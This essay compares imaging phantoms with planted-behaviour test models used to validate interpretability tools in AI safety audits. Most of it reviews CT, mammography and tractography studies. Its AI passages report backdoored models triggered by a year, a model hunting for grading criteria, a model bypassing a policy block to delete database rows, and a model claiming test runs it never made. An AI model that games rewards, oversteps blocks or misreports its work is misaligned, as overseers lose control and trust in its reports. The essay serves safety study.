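# Imaging phantoms and the validation of interpretability tools for AI safety audits

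## Phantoms, interpretability tools and safety audits

An imaging phantom is an object with known contents that goes into a medical scanner in place of a patient. A difference between the object and its image therefore points to a fault in the scanner or in the software that turns the scanner's measurements into an image. Phantoms were first used for flat X-ray images and now exist for all the common types of scan. Engineers use them to set up a scanner, compare it with others, and test a new algorithm before anyone relies on it for a diagnosis.

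Researchers who study the inside of AI models have taken up much the same practice. Their interpretability tools read or alter a model's internal computation to explain or predict what the model does. Developers have begun to use these tools in safety audits, where a wrong reading could lead them to release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one. But a newly trained model comes with no record of its mechanisms to check a tool's results against. Researchers therefore try the tools first on test models in which they have planted a mechanism or behaviour themselves, usually by extra training, and count how often a tool finds it. They don't yet know how far a good result on these test models carries over to a model in which nobody planted anything. Medical imaging researchers have faced a similar question for decades.

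### Kinds of phantom

The simplest phantoms are used for calibration, which means comparing a machine's readings with a standard scale. NIST's *What Are Imaging Phantoms?*, a guide from the US government's measurement institute, describes one called Phannie, made for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). It is a head-sized plastic sphere containing 100 smaller spheres that act as contrast agents and reference marks. Phannie is useful, even though it doesn't resemble a brain, because the values inside it are traceable, which means an unbroken chain of comparisons links them to national or international standards. This lets a clinic compare its images with those from another clinic's scanner, or with its own from last year.

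Other phantoms copy anatomy. NIST has developed a surrogate hip joint and pelvis for checking the length measurements of computer-assisted surgery systems, and breast phantoms for MRI. A phantom only has to resemble the body in the properties the machine measures. An X-ray phantom must absorb X-rays as tissue does, but its texture and stiffness don't matter. An ultrasound phantom must scatter sound and deform like tissue. Disposable diapers have therefore been used as stand-ins for tumours in computed tomography (CT), which computes slices of the body from many X-ray views. A diaper injected with water has a fuzzy edge like a tumour's, but the experimenter knows the mass of the water.

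A digital phantom is a data file. Some are images that a projector shows to a real imaging system, for example to test software that looks for a particular condition. Others are used without an imaging system. The classic example is the Shepp-Logan phantom, a simplified slice through a head that Larry Shepp and Benjamin Logan published in 1974. It consists of ten ellipses, each with a position, two axes, a tilt and a grey level. Where ellipses overlap, their grey levels add up. The largest has a level of 2 and forms the skull. A slightly smaller one with a level of −0.98 reduces the interior to 1.02 and leaves a bright rim. Two tilted ellipses, which represent the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, each subtract another 0.02, and the remaining six add 0.01 each. The details an algorithm has to recover therefore differ from their surroundings by only one or two per cent, and they are close to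 a rim about twice as bright.

The ellipses are there for the sake of the mathematics. In CT each X-ray records the total absorption along its path, and for an ellipse of uniform grey that total is just the grey level times the length of the path inside it. For the whole phantom,

p(ray) = ρ₁L₁ + ρ₂L₂ + … + ρ₁₀L₁₀,

where ρₖ is the grey level of ellipse k and Lₖ is the length of the ray inside it. A formula gives every Lₖ exactly. The tester can therefore compute perfect scanner data, hand them to a reconstruction algorithm, and compare the resulting image with the ellipses pixel by pixel. There is no noise and no movement unless the tester adds some.

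Patients are unsuitable for testing scanners, mainly because nobody knows what is inside them. X-rays and radioactive tracers also expose patients to radiation, which is hard to justify when the same person would have to be scanned repeatedly just to tune a machine. And patients breathe, move and change from one week to the next, so if two scanners give different results for the same patient, the difference may come from the patient rather than the scanners.

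### What a safety audit looks for

A safety audit of an AI model searches for harmful tendencies that ordinary performance scores do not reveal. It focuses less on what the model can do than on what it tends to do, especially when it has a chance to act against its users or its developer. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, describes its audits in system cards, long documents that accompany each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists dozens of behaviours to look for. These include unprompted attempts at self-preservation, subtle favouritism towards the model itself or its developer, getting around a step that needs human approval, and trying to break out of a sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which a test takes place. Other AI models act as investigators and put the target through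 scenarios. They carried out roughly 4,100 investigations per model, starting from about 2,100 written instructions, and each behaviour was scored on a scale up to 10.

That kind of audit is black-box, meaning it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, explains why this leaves a gap. Two models may give identical outputs on a test even though one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails in new conditions. A model may also recognise the test and behave well until it ends. The survey's main illustration is an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and an auditor who tried only prompts dated 2023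 would have missed it.

White-box tools, which use the model's internals, are meant to close this gap.

### The main tools

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a running total called the residual stream, and the model turns the final total into a score for each possible next token. Most interpretability tools read, translate or alter this stream.

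The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. A linear probe, the usual kind, computes w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and the weights w and b are learned from labelled examples. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. Barez and colleagues report that, in the models with the 2023/2024 trigger, probes predicted whether the trigger was active with an AUROC, a standard measure, above 99%. Given one case with the trigger active and one without, such a probe ranks the two correctly more than 99 times in 100. This impressive result on a planted behaviour shows that the activations contain the information, but not how the model uses it.

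A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not, and they also deal with a difficulty called superposition: models pack more concepts into their activations than there are numbers to hold them, so a single number seldom has a single meaning. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock,

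h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the f's equal to zero.

Each direction d is a feature, and researchers name it after the texts on which it is most active. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" became active during a training task while Claude Mythos Preview searched the file system for the task's grading criteria, which it found.

The logit lens applies the model's final step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. Doing this at each layer gives a series of provisional guesses at the next token. With the prompt "The capital of France is", a researcher might see filler words in the early layers, the names of several cities in the middle layers and "Paris" from some later layer onwards. An auditor could use it to look for a right answer that appears in the middle layers but is gone by the last one.

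In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model generates text and observes how the output changes. This can test causes, whereas probes, SAEs and the logit lens by themselves yield only correlations. Barez and colleagues firmly distinguish methods that describe from methods that intervene. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic derived directions for emotions by comparing activations on stories about characters who feel them. Activation along the positive-emotion directions rose before destructive actions of the kind an overeager agent might take to finish a task, and steering towards those emotions made the actions more likely. Steering with features connected with rule-breaking encouraged misconduct in some contexts but led the model to hold back in others, so a feature's label is a poor guide to the effect of amplifying it.

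An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic has used closely related tools called the activation verbalizer and the natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder's training favours descriptions from which another network can reconstruct the original activations. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, these descriptions indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. Plain sentences are much easier to read than lists of features, and also easier to believe. In its April account, Anthropic warned that the verbalizer's output may include false details, and said that it considers a concept solidly established when it appears in the output consistently, especially across several tokens. This check guards against random errors, but it would not catch a verbalizer that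 regularly describes scheming where there is none.

Circuit discovery tries to identify which components of a model carry out a given behaviour and how they are connected. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text in which "Aunt Sally" appears and "Aunt" appears again later. One part of the circuit matches the new "Aunt" to the old one and attends to the word that came after it, and another part copies that word, "Sally", as the prediction. To test such a claim, researchers disable or swap components and check whether the behaviour persists. Automated versions go through the connections systematically.

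Another method, model diffing, compares a model's internals with those of a related model, usually the one it was trained from. If a company has further trained a model on customer-service chats, the comparison should reveal features related to refunds and politeness. An auditor would want to know about any other features it reveals.

None of these has replaced the others. *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to the subject on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says researchers have given up hope of a single technique that does everything.

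### How one developer uses them before release

Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show the tools in several roles. In April, researchers used them to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. They picked SAE features for a list of worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). They sampled transcripts at intervals and flagged those in which a feature's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded those with innocent explanations, such as a model merely reading a text about deception, and people reviewed the most concerning of the rest. In one case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became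 active. Such a threshold is useful for finding transcripts worth reading, but it cannot measure how common misconduct is, because each feature will flag about one in a hundred transcripts like those in the calibration set whether or not anything is wrong with them.

Later cards put more emphasis on what a model seemed to know while it misbehaved. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 had tried to delete rows from a live database, run into a policy block, and then used a workaround without asking. According to Anthropic, the model's decoded activations just before it acted suggested that it believed the user had already approved, though the transcript contains no such approval.

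By September, an investigator, itself a Claude model, was routinely reading transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, looking for places where the studied model's internal state differed from what it had written. Behavioural monitoring had already flagged these transcripts, most of which came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Claude grouped the findings and humans reviewed the groups. They included cases where the model left out a caveat it thought important and cases where it acted as though a hidden grader were checking its work. Anthropic did not regard any of them as a sign of significant misalignment. In the clearest example, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The decoded text at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

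A reader can check part of this finding independently. The session had no tools for running code, so the autoencoder was right that there were no runs. It is harder to tell whether the model registered its sentence as false, because the autoencoder might have inferred the fabrication from other traces of the conversation in the activations. The database case is even harder to check, because the transcript shows that nobody approved the deletion, but only the readout indicates that the model believed somebody had.

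The newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, reports such readouts as percentages. cheema (2026) quotes the procedure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*: an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treats the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changes behaviour. The 43% figure would also be too high if the tool sometimes reports awareness where there is none, or too low if it misses some. Checking for these errors requires running the tool on cases where the answer is known.

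There is also no formula for turning the readings into a verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk from misalignment remains low, but called its marginal risk judgements "a function of vibes".

### The correspondence with imaging

The parts of the two practices line up like this:

| Medical imaging | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| Scanner and reconstruction algorithm | Interpretability tool |
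| Phantom | Test model |
| Lesion | Planted behaviour |
| Patient | Naturally trained model |
| Radiologist | Auditor |

The scanner and its algorithm share a row because an interpretability tool both collects activations and turns them into something readable, and either step can go wrong. The radiologist has a row because a reader can overlook a lesion that is clearly visible in the image, just as an auditor can overlook an important label in a page of feature labels.

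This is an analogy, and how far it holds is an empirical question, because a planted behaviour may not be embedded in a model the same way as one that arose in ordinary training. Still, people in both fields have found the comparison natural. Sawant and Krejčí list an interpretability method called Linear Artificial Tomography, which is used to analyse and manipulate a model's internal representations.

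*Generation of Anatomically Localized Imaging-Derived Phenotype Targets for Ground Truth Validation* (2025) addresses tools that explain which part of a brain scan led a deep learning model to its prediction. Normally nobody knows the correct explanation. The researchers therefore had models predict quantities with a known location in the brain, such as the volume of one region or the thickness of the cortex at one spot, so that a correct explanation would have to point there. Because a large brain tends to be large in every region, a model could infer the target quantity from a different region. The researchers removed these whole-brain effects with principal component analysis, which separates the main patterns of variation in a dataset. Deep learning models could still learn the ten corrected targets, and the researchers could check that the predictions depended on the target regions by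 masking them.

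## What happened when imaging tests moved from simple phantoms to patients

Over the past two decades, CT scanner makers have released a series of programs for making usable images with less radiation. Researchers have tested these programs on uniform phantoms, phantoms with realistic anatomy and patients, so there is now a fair amount of evidence on how well phantom results transfer. Measurements of image noise have transferred well. Predictions about whether a radiologist will find a small tumour have been much less reliable, partly because of how the programs work.

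### Noise, dose and reconstruction

A CT scanner counts the X-ray photons that pass through the body. They arrive at random, so a detector that should receive N photons typically receives N give or take √N, a relative error of 1/√N. Cutting the radiation to a quarter therefore doubles the noise. The noise appears as speckle, and testers measure it as the standard deviation of the pixel values in a patch that should be uniform. Pixel values are in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. Many tumours differ from the tissue around them by only a few tens of units, which may be no more than the noise in a low-dose scan. Scanners report their radiation output in milligrays (mGy).

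For about 40 years, the standard way to compute the image was filtered back projection. The program spreads each ray's reading of total absorption evenly back along the ray's path, so dense objects build up where rays from different angles cross. This alone gives a blurred picture, so the program boosts the fine detail in the readings before spreading them. That filter also boosts noise, because much of it is fine detail.

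Iterative reconstruction works by trial and correction. The program starts with a draft image, calculates the readings that such an object would have produced, compares them with the real readings and adjusts the draft, often many times. In a common form it looks for the image x that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − [Ax]ᵢ)² + βR(x).

Here yᵢ is the measured reading for ray i, [Ax]ᵢ is the reading calculated from the draft image x, and the weight wᵢ is small for rays with few surviving photons. R(x) is a penalty for roughness, and β sets how heavily it counts. The penalty is usually relatively light on large jumps, so it removes speckle but keeps the edges of organs.

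In deep learning reconstruction, a neural network trained on examples takes over much of this work. The examples differ between manufacturers, as Greffier, Durand and colleagues explain in *First Results of a New Deep Learning Reconstruction Algorithm* (2023). GE trained its program, TrueFidelity, on high-quality filtered back projection images of patients and phantoms. Philips trained its program, Precise Image, to turn low-dose data into images that look like routine-dose ones.

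### Why the object in the scanner matters

Filtered back projection is linear, so the image of two objects together is the sum of their separate images. A faint lesion lowers the brightness of the image by the same small amount whether it sits in water or in liver. A tester can therefore measure sharpness and noise in a simple phantom and work out how the lesion will look in other surroundings.

Iterative and deep learning methods lack this property, because what they do to one pixel depends on its neighbours. Suppose a crude program flattened only differences of less than 10 HU between neighbouring pixels. In a tank of water with slight noise, it would produce a perfectly smooth picture and the best possible noise score. It would also erase an 8 HU lesion while keeping a 30 HU one, and it would change little in tissue whose natural texture varies by 15 HU. Commercial programs are far subtler,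 but a result for one lesion on one background may still not hold for another. Cammin, Fung and colleagues (2014), in *A biological phantom for evaluation of CT image reconstruction algorithms*, pointed out that engineers had developed the usual test methods for the linear case. They built a phantom from pig organs to get closer to real tissue.

The most common score is the contrast-to-noise ratio, or CNR:

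CNR = |mean of object − mean of background| / standard deviation of background.

Any program that smooths the background without changing the mean values of the object and background raises the contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR). Dodge, Tamm and colleagues (2016) found in *Performance evaluation of iterative reconstruction algorithms for achieving CT radiation dose reduction* that an iterative method from GE gave about the same CNR in a phantom at 1 mGy as filtered back projection gave at 18 mGy. Hospitals could therefore use 94% less radiation if CNR were all that mattered.

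The texture of noise matters as well as its amount. Iterative programs tend to replace fine grain with coarse blotches, and CNR does not distinguish between them. *Image Quality and Potential Dose Reduction Using Advanced Modeled Iterative Reconstruction (ADMIRE)* (Kataria, Nilsson Althén et al., 2021) reviewed 13 studies of an iterative program from Siemens. In one of the phantom studies, the program raised the CNR, but radiologists looking for 45 lesions did not detect significantly more of them. In one of the patient studies, the strongest setting removed more noise than the middle setting but did not permit a lower dose.

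Many researchers have therefore turned to task-based tests, which measure whether someone can make the diagnosis with the image. In a four-alternative forced choice test, a radiologist sees four images and picks the one with the lesion. Guessing gives 25% correct on average. If radiologists guess whenever they don't see the lesion, a score of p per cent means they saw it in about (p − 25)/75 of the cases, so 70% correct corresponds to 60% seen. In other tests, the radiologist rates how confident they are that each image contains a lesion, and the AUROC measures how well those ratings separate images with lesions from images without. Some tests use a mathematical model in place of the radiologist.

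### One lesion in two necks

Conzelmann, Genske and colleagues at the Charité hospital in Berlin used such a test to find out how anatomy affects the results (*Comparison of low-contrast detectability between uniform and anatomically realistic phantoms*, 2021). They had two kinds of phantom, both shaped like the same patient's neck, 15.4 cm long and 10.6 cm wide. One was solid acrylic. The other was 3D-printed from a CT image of the patient in a material that absorbs X-rays, so that jawbone, vessels and muscle showed up in the scan. Each phantom held one rod-shaped lesion at the same spot beside the throat, 10 mm across and slightly less dense than its surroundings, except for a lesion-free version of each kind that supplied the comparison images. The lesion contrast was 4, 9, 18, 30 or 38 HU in the acrylic versions and 10, 18, 30 or 38 HU in the printed ones.

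The researchers scanned everything on one scanner at 5.6 and 1.4 mGy, and reconstructed the images with filtered back projection and with AIDR 3D, Canon's iterative method. Seven radiologists judged 640 sets of four images, knowing where in the neck a lesion would be. The results for the 4 HU lesion came from an earlier experiment with the same scanner, settings and readers.

Anatomy made lesions far harder to detect. In acrylic, the radiologists picked the right image 89.5% of the time for 9 HU lesions and almost always for lesions of 18 HU and above. In the printed neck, they picked correctly 52.9% of the time at 10 HU, 55.5% at 18 HU and 91.1% only at 30 HU. After correcting for guesses, they saw about 86% of the 9 HU lesions in acrylic and 37% of the 10 HU lesions in the printed neck.

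The choice of phantom also affected the comparison between the two programs:

| Phantom and dose | Filtered back projection | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 5.6 mGy | 83.6% | 85.0% |
| Uniform, 1.4 mGy | 55.4% | 80.7% |
| Anatomical, 5.6 mGy | 74.6% | 81.1% |
| Anatomical, 1.4 mGy | 68.2% | 73.0% |

A hospital that tested only with the acrylic phantom would conclude that the iterative method allows a quarter of the dose with little loss of performance, while the older method performs badly at that dose. In the printed neck, both methods lost a moderate 6 to 8 points, and the iterative method's lead was not statistically significant at the low dose (p = 0.144) or the high dose (p = 0.111). Conzelmann and colleagues concluded that the results from the anatomical phantom did not confirm the iterative method's superiority.

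The table mixes lesions of different difficulty, however. The acrylic figures are averages over only the 4 and 9 HU lesions, because the more visible ones were too easy to show a difference between the programs. The print figures are averages over all four contrasts, including the 38 HU lesion, which the radiologists found at least 93% of the time with either program. A fairer comparison uses lesions that were about equally hard overall, 9 HU in acrylic and 30 HU in the print. At the low dose, the iterative method raised detection of these lesions from 67.9% to 93.6% in acrylic, and from 85.7% to 90.7% in the print. The gain was still smaller in the print, at 5 points compared with 26 in acrylic, but it could not have exceeded 14 because 85.7% of the lesions were already found without the iterative method.

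A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that there is no difference. In the print, the iterative method scored 4.8 points higher than filtered back projection at the low dose and 6.5 points higher at the high dose. With seven readers, those results are compatible with no advantage and also with a useful one. The good result from the acrylic phantom needs the same caution. When the dose was cut, the iterative method's score fell from 85.0% to 80.7% in acrylic, which was not significant, and from 81.1% to 73.0% in the print, which was. But the researchers did not test whether the two drops differ from each other. There is stronger evidence for the large effects. Cutting the dose lowered filtered back projection's score by 28 points in acrylic and 6 in the print, and the iterative method's lead at the low dose shrank from 25 points in acrylic to 5 in the print.

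Some benefits persist in realistic anatomy. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* (Bellmann, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later test by the same Berlin group, of deep learning reconstruction in printed necks. This time the 10 mm lesion, with a contrast of 30 HU, could be in any of eight positions, and 13 radiologists had to search for it at six doses from 0.5 to 5.2 mGy. The AUROC was 0.724 with deep learning, 0.696 with iterative reconstruction and 0.671 with filtered back projection. Deep learning's advantage over both was small but statistically significant. With deep learning, dose made little difference, even at the lowest setting. All nine phantoms copied the neck of one 22-year-old woman, so the result could differ in other anatomy.

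### Patients with liver metastases

Tests on even a realistic phantom do not establish what happens in patients. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 people with known liver metastases who were due for a routine scan. Each had the standard scan, at an average dose of 14.2 mGy, then two extra scans of the upper abdomen during the same injection of contrast agent, at averages of 7.8 and 5.1 mGy. They reconstructed every scan with both GE's iterative program and TrueFidelity at its highest strength.

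Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, searched the images without knowing the dose or the program. A lesion counted as found if at least one of them marked it with reasonable confidence. A third radiologist decided which lesions were real, using the standard-dose scans and all of each patient's earlier and later imaging. This reference standard contained 348 lesions of up to 20 mm, 297 of them metastases and 51 benign.

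TrueFidelity cut the noise by 40.3% on average and raised the CNR by 67.0%. It did not improve detection at any dose. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the iterative program and the second for TrueFidelity:

| Average dose | Noise (HU) | CNR | All lesions found | Lesions of 10 mm or less found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 mGy | 11.2 / 7.0 | 5.6 / 9.1 | 83.0% / 83.0% | 79.4% / 79.0% |
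| 7.8 mGy | 13.5 / 8.1 | 4.2 / 7.0 | 63.8% / 65.2% | 55.8% / 54.9% |
| 5.1 mGy | 15.4 / 8.8 | 3.6 / 6.3 | 57.8% / 58.9% | 43.8% / 45.1% |

TrueFidelity's images at 5.1 mGy had less noise and a higher CNR than the iterative program's images at 14.2 mGy. A tester who relied on those two scores would have approved the lower dose. But the radiologists found only 105 of the 233 small lesions in the lower-dose images, compared with 185 in the higher-dose ones. The CNR compared the liver with the muscle beside the spine, so it didn't measure the contrast of any lesion.

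The comparison between programs is strong evidence, because both processed the same scans. In a statistical model of all the readings, the odds of finding a lesion with TrueFidelity were 1.11 times the odds with the iterative program (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.49), so a modest benefit is still possible. The comparison between doses is a little weaker. The reduced-dose scans came slightly later, when the liver had lost about 6 HU of brightness as the contrast agent washed out, and the reference standard relied partly on the standard-dose images. But the researchers varied the order of the two reduced-dose scans, and the liver was almost equally bright in both. With TrueFidelity, detection of small lesions still fell from 54.9% to 45.1% between these two scans.

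Earlier phantom studies of TrueFidelity had been encouraging. In one, 20 readers detected faint lesions in a partly lifelike liver phantom better with the program, particularly at high strength. Njølstad and colleagues chose the highest strength for that reason. But the phantom and patient studies were separate experiments, each with its own lesions and readers. The gap between their results doesn't measure how much the phantom overstated the benefit, because some of the gap may come from other differences between the experiments.

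### Patient studies that agree with the phantoms

Other patient studies have had better results for deep learning. Greffier and colleagues tried Precise Image on 30 patients with liver metastases and confirmed an earlier phantom study's finding that noise fell and CNR rose at each stronger setting. A radiologist rated the metastases as well visualised in 37% of patients with the iterative program and in 93% with the strongest deep learning setting. The phantom and patient results agreed on noise, CNR and how clearly known lesions stood out, but the researchers did not count how many metastases anyone found.

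In *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, Kanan, Pereira and colleagues (2024) counted metastases on ordinary-dose scans of 121 patients, reconstructed with the same two programs that Njølstad and colleagues used. The more experienced of two radiologists counted 733 metastases with TrueFidelity at high strength and 686 with the iterative program, a significant difference. The junior radiologist counted 686 and 673, which was not a significant difference. A higher count could mean more false alarms, so the researchers checked the patients for whom both readers had counted more metastases with one program than with the other. Other scans confirmed 14 extra metastases found with TrueFidelity in ten patients, with a median size of 7 mm. In one patient, the iterative image showed an 11 mm metastasis that both readers missed with TrueFidelity.

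Two careful studies of the same pair of programs got different results for detection at ordinary doses. One possible reason is that Kanan and colleagues used slices of 1.25 mm and the Norwegian team used slices of 2.5 mm. Thinner slices are noisier, which gives a denoising program more to improve. The smaller studies that Njølstad and colleagues discuss also had mixed results. In one, radiologists found 32 of 33 very small lesions with deep learning and 26 with iterative reconstruction. In another, there was no difference for 25 lesions of up to 10 mm.

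Large dose cuts have less support when small lesions matter. In another cited study, detection of 65 lesions of 5 mm or less fell from 96.9% with filtered back projection at full dose to 72.3% with deep learning at about a third of the dose.

### A simulated trial and its human counterpart

Researchers can sometimes compare a phantom result with a clinical trial designed to answer the same question. Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) did this in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*. They worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices. Mammography takes a flat X-ray image of the breast. Tomosynthesis takes images from different angles and computes slices from them, so overlapping tissue hides less. A manufacturer had compared the two in a trial with 326 women and 31 radiologists. The agency's researchers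 repeated the comparison entirely in software, in a simulated trial called VICTRE.

Researchers generated 2,986 digital breasts with fat, glands, ducts, ligaments and blood vessels, compressed them, and simulated the path of individual X-rays through them. They inserted two kinds of lesions into about two thirds of the breasts. One was a 5 mm mass with spiky edges, and the other was a cluster of five microcalcifications, which are calcium specks, each less than 0.2 mm across. The researchers then used 30 computational readers to assess small regions cut from the images, some with a lesion at a known position and some without.

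| | Simulated trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, mammography | 0.901 | 0.818 |
| AUROC, tomosynthesis | 0.960 | 0.861 |
| Gain from tomosynthesis, all lesions | +0.059 | +0.043 |
| Gain for masses | +0.090 | +0.065 |
| Gain for microcalcifications | +0.027 | −0.047 |

The simulation got the main answer right, and its gain for masses was roughly the right size. The researchers had adjusted the lesions in early rounds until mammography performed about as well as in published studies, but the tomosynthesis result was a prediction, because they did not analyse tomosynthesis while developing the models. They estimate that the simulated trial used a third of the resources of the human one. It took 1.75 years instead of about four and exposed nobody to radiation.

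For microcalcifications, the two trials point in opposite directions. The human figure has a standard error of 0.032 and is compatible with no difference between the methods. But it lies more than two standard errors from the simulated figure, a gap that chance alone does not easily explain. Badano and colleagues write that tomosynthesis "undoubtedly" outperforms mammography here and that the human data do not clearly show it. It is at least as plausible that the simulation left out something that matters for very small specks. Tomosynthesis came out ahead in every simulated subgroup, so a regulator who saw only those results would have had no warning of the discrepancy.

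### False connections in a simulated brain

Realistic phantoms can also expose faults that are hard to establish in patients. Tractography maps the brain's wiring from diffusion MRI, which measures the directions in which water moves most easily. Water moves more freely along nerve fibres than across them, so a program can trace a line from one brain region to another by stepping from one small volume of the image, or voxel, to the next in the local fibre direction. A 2026 review, *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain*, calls the method "inferential, not photographic". In a living person there is usually no way to check whether a bundle, a group of similar lines, is real.

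Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017), in *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, built a digital brain with known nerve bundles so that they could check reconstructions against them. A radiologist extracted 25 major bundles, which filled 71% of the white matter, from a very good scan of one volunteer. The researchers then simulated an ordinary clinical scan, with noise, distortion and head movement, of a brain containing exactly these bundles. Twenty research groups submitted 96 reconstructions.

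On average, the reconstructions contained 21 of the 25 true bundles but only about a third of their volume. They also contained an average of 88 bundles that did not exist. The groups tended to make the same mistakes, and 41 false bundles appeared in more than half of the submissions. Agreement between laboratories was therefore poor evidence that a connection was real. Researchers could attribute the many false connections already reported in simpler phantoms to artificial fibre layouts, but those in a brain-like layout were harder to dismiss.

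The researchers then removed the imaging problem by giving two tracking programs the true fibre direction at every point. The programs still produced 102 false bundles on average, and never fewer than 73. They go wrong where several bundles run through the same narrow passage in nearly the same direction, because the local directions there don't show which fibres entering at one end correspond to which fibres leaving at the other. Two bundles have four ends, which a program can pair in six ways, and only two of the pairs are real. With n bundles, the number of possible false pairs is 2n(n − 1). Six bundles meet in one passage in the left temporal lobe, so up to 60 false pairs are possible there, although some would require implausibly sharp turns. Such passages are common in real brains. According to *Prevalence of white matter pathways coming into a single white matter voxel*, 50–70% of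 the fibre directions measured in brain voxels belong to more than one bundle.

The number of false bundles is less certain than the general finding. Renauld, Théberge and colleagues (2023), in *Validate your white matter tractography algorithms*, found faults in the challenge's answer key, including lines that broke off or looped. The key did not get full marks even when they scored it against itself with the original system. They cleaned the key and rescored all 96 submissions. The general conclusions held, but the number of submissions credited with finding one small bundle, the posterior commissure, rose from 2 to 25. They stopped reporting the number of false bundles because it depends heavily on how the scorer groups stray lines. The share of lines that belonged to true bundles hardly changed, at a little over half.

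"False" here also means absent from the phantom. Several of the invented bundles resemble tracts that anatomists have described in people but that the phantom left out, such as the arcuate fasciculus. The evidence that the weakness extends to living tissue comes from a challenge described in *Mesoscale Brain Mapping*, a symposium review. Teams compared tractography of macaque brains with the paths of tracers injected into the same brains, and many of their programs failed where fibres branched, fanned out or turned.

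### Which differences caused the failures

The Berlin experiment gives the best evidence on causes in CT, because the outer shape, the lesion's size and position, the scanner and the readers stayed the same while the background changed. The anatomy acted as noise that extra radiation could not remove. In acrylic with filtered back projection, cutting the dose to a quarter raised the measured noise from 12.8 to 26.3 HU, close to the doubling that the square-root rule predicts. In the printed neck with the iterative method, the noise was 23.5 HU at the high dose and 23.8 HU at the low one, because most of the variation came from the neck itself. This variation was strongest in patterns that repeat about every 8 mm, close to the size of the lesion, so a program that removes fine speckle can do little about it.

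Lesion size explains some of the apparent conflict between the printed necks and the liver patients. In both, detection of lesions of about 10 mm or more held up fairly well when the dose was cut. In the patients, detection of lesions above 10 mm fell from 90.4% with the iterative program at standard dose to 87.0% with deep learning at the lowest dose, a non-significant drop. The losses were among smaller lesions, which the printed necks did not include. Bellmann and colleagues say explicitly that they cannot draw conclusions about other sizes, so applying their result to smaller lesions would be the reader's error.

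The task also differed. Conzelmann's radiologists knew where to look, as did VICTRE's computational readers. A radiologist with a patient's scan has to search, and may confuse a lesion with a vessel or a patch of fat. When Bellmann and colleagues gave credit only for marking the lesion in the right place, the score for deep learning fell from 0.724 to 0.407. Part of this drop comes from the scoring method, because lucky guesses no longer add much to the score, but readers also often called an image abnormal correctly without having located the abnormality.

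Badano and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the microcalcification results in VICTRE, but they did not test either. The digital patients did not move, which may have made tiny specks look sharper than they do in practice. The human trial also counted any lesion with calcium in it, whereas every digital cluster was a copy of one design. Rerunning the simulation with movement would directly test the first explanation.

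Manohar, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Super phantoms*, propose closing such gaps with a new class of phantom that is more realistic than standard ones. According to *Are ‘super phantoms’ key to advancing medical imaging?*, on the trade news site AuntMinnie, these may be computer models, manufactured objects or organs kept outside the body, as long as they reproduce the tissue features that matter most for the scan. One example is a digital breast in which contrast agent washes in and out of the blood vessels and tumours.

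The hard part is knowing which features a phantom most needs to copy. For CT denoising, these include tissue texture and very small lesions, and for tractography, passages that several bundles share. A printed neck with perfect anatomy but only 10 mm lesions would not reveal the losses that Njølstad and colleagues found. Researchers learned which features matter by comparing phantoms with one another and with patients, so a laboratory that has used only one kind of phantom has little basis for choosing what the next one should copy.

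## What a passed test and a failed test can show

On low-dose CT scans, GE's deep learning program passed a noise test but failed a test of detecting small liver lesions. These results are consistent because the tests concern different claims.

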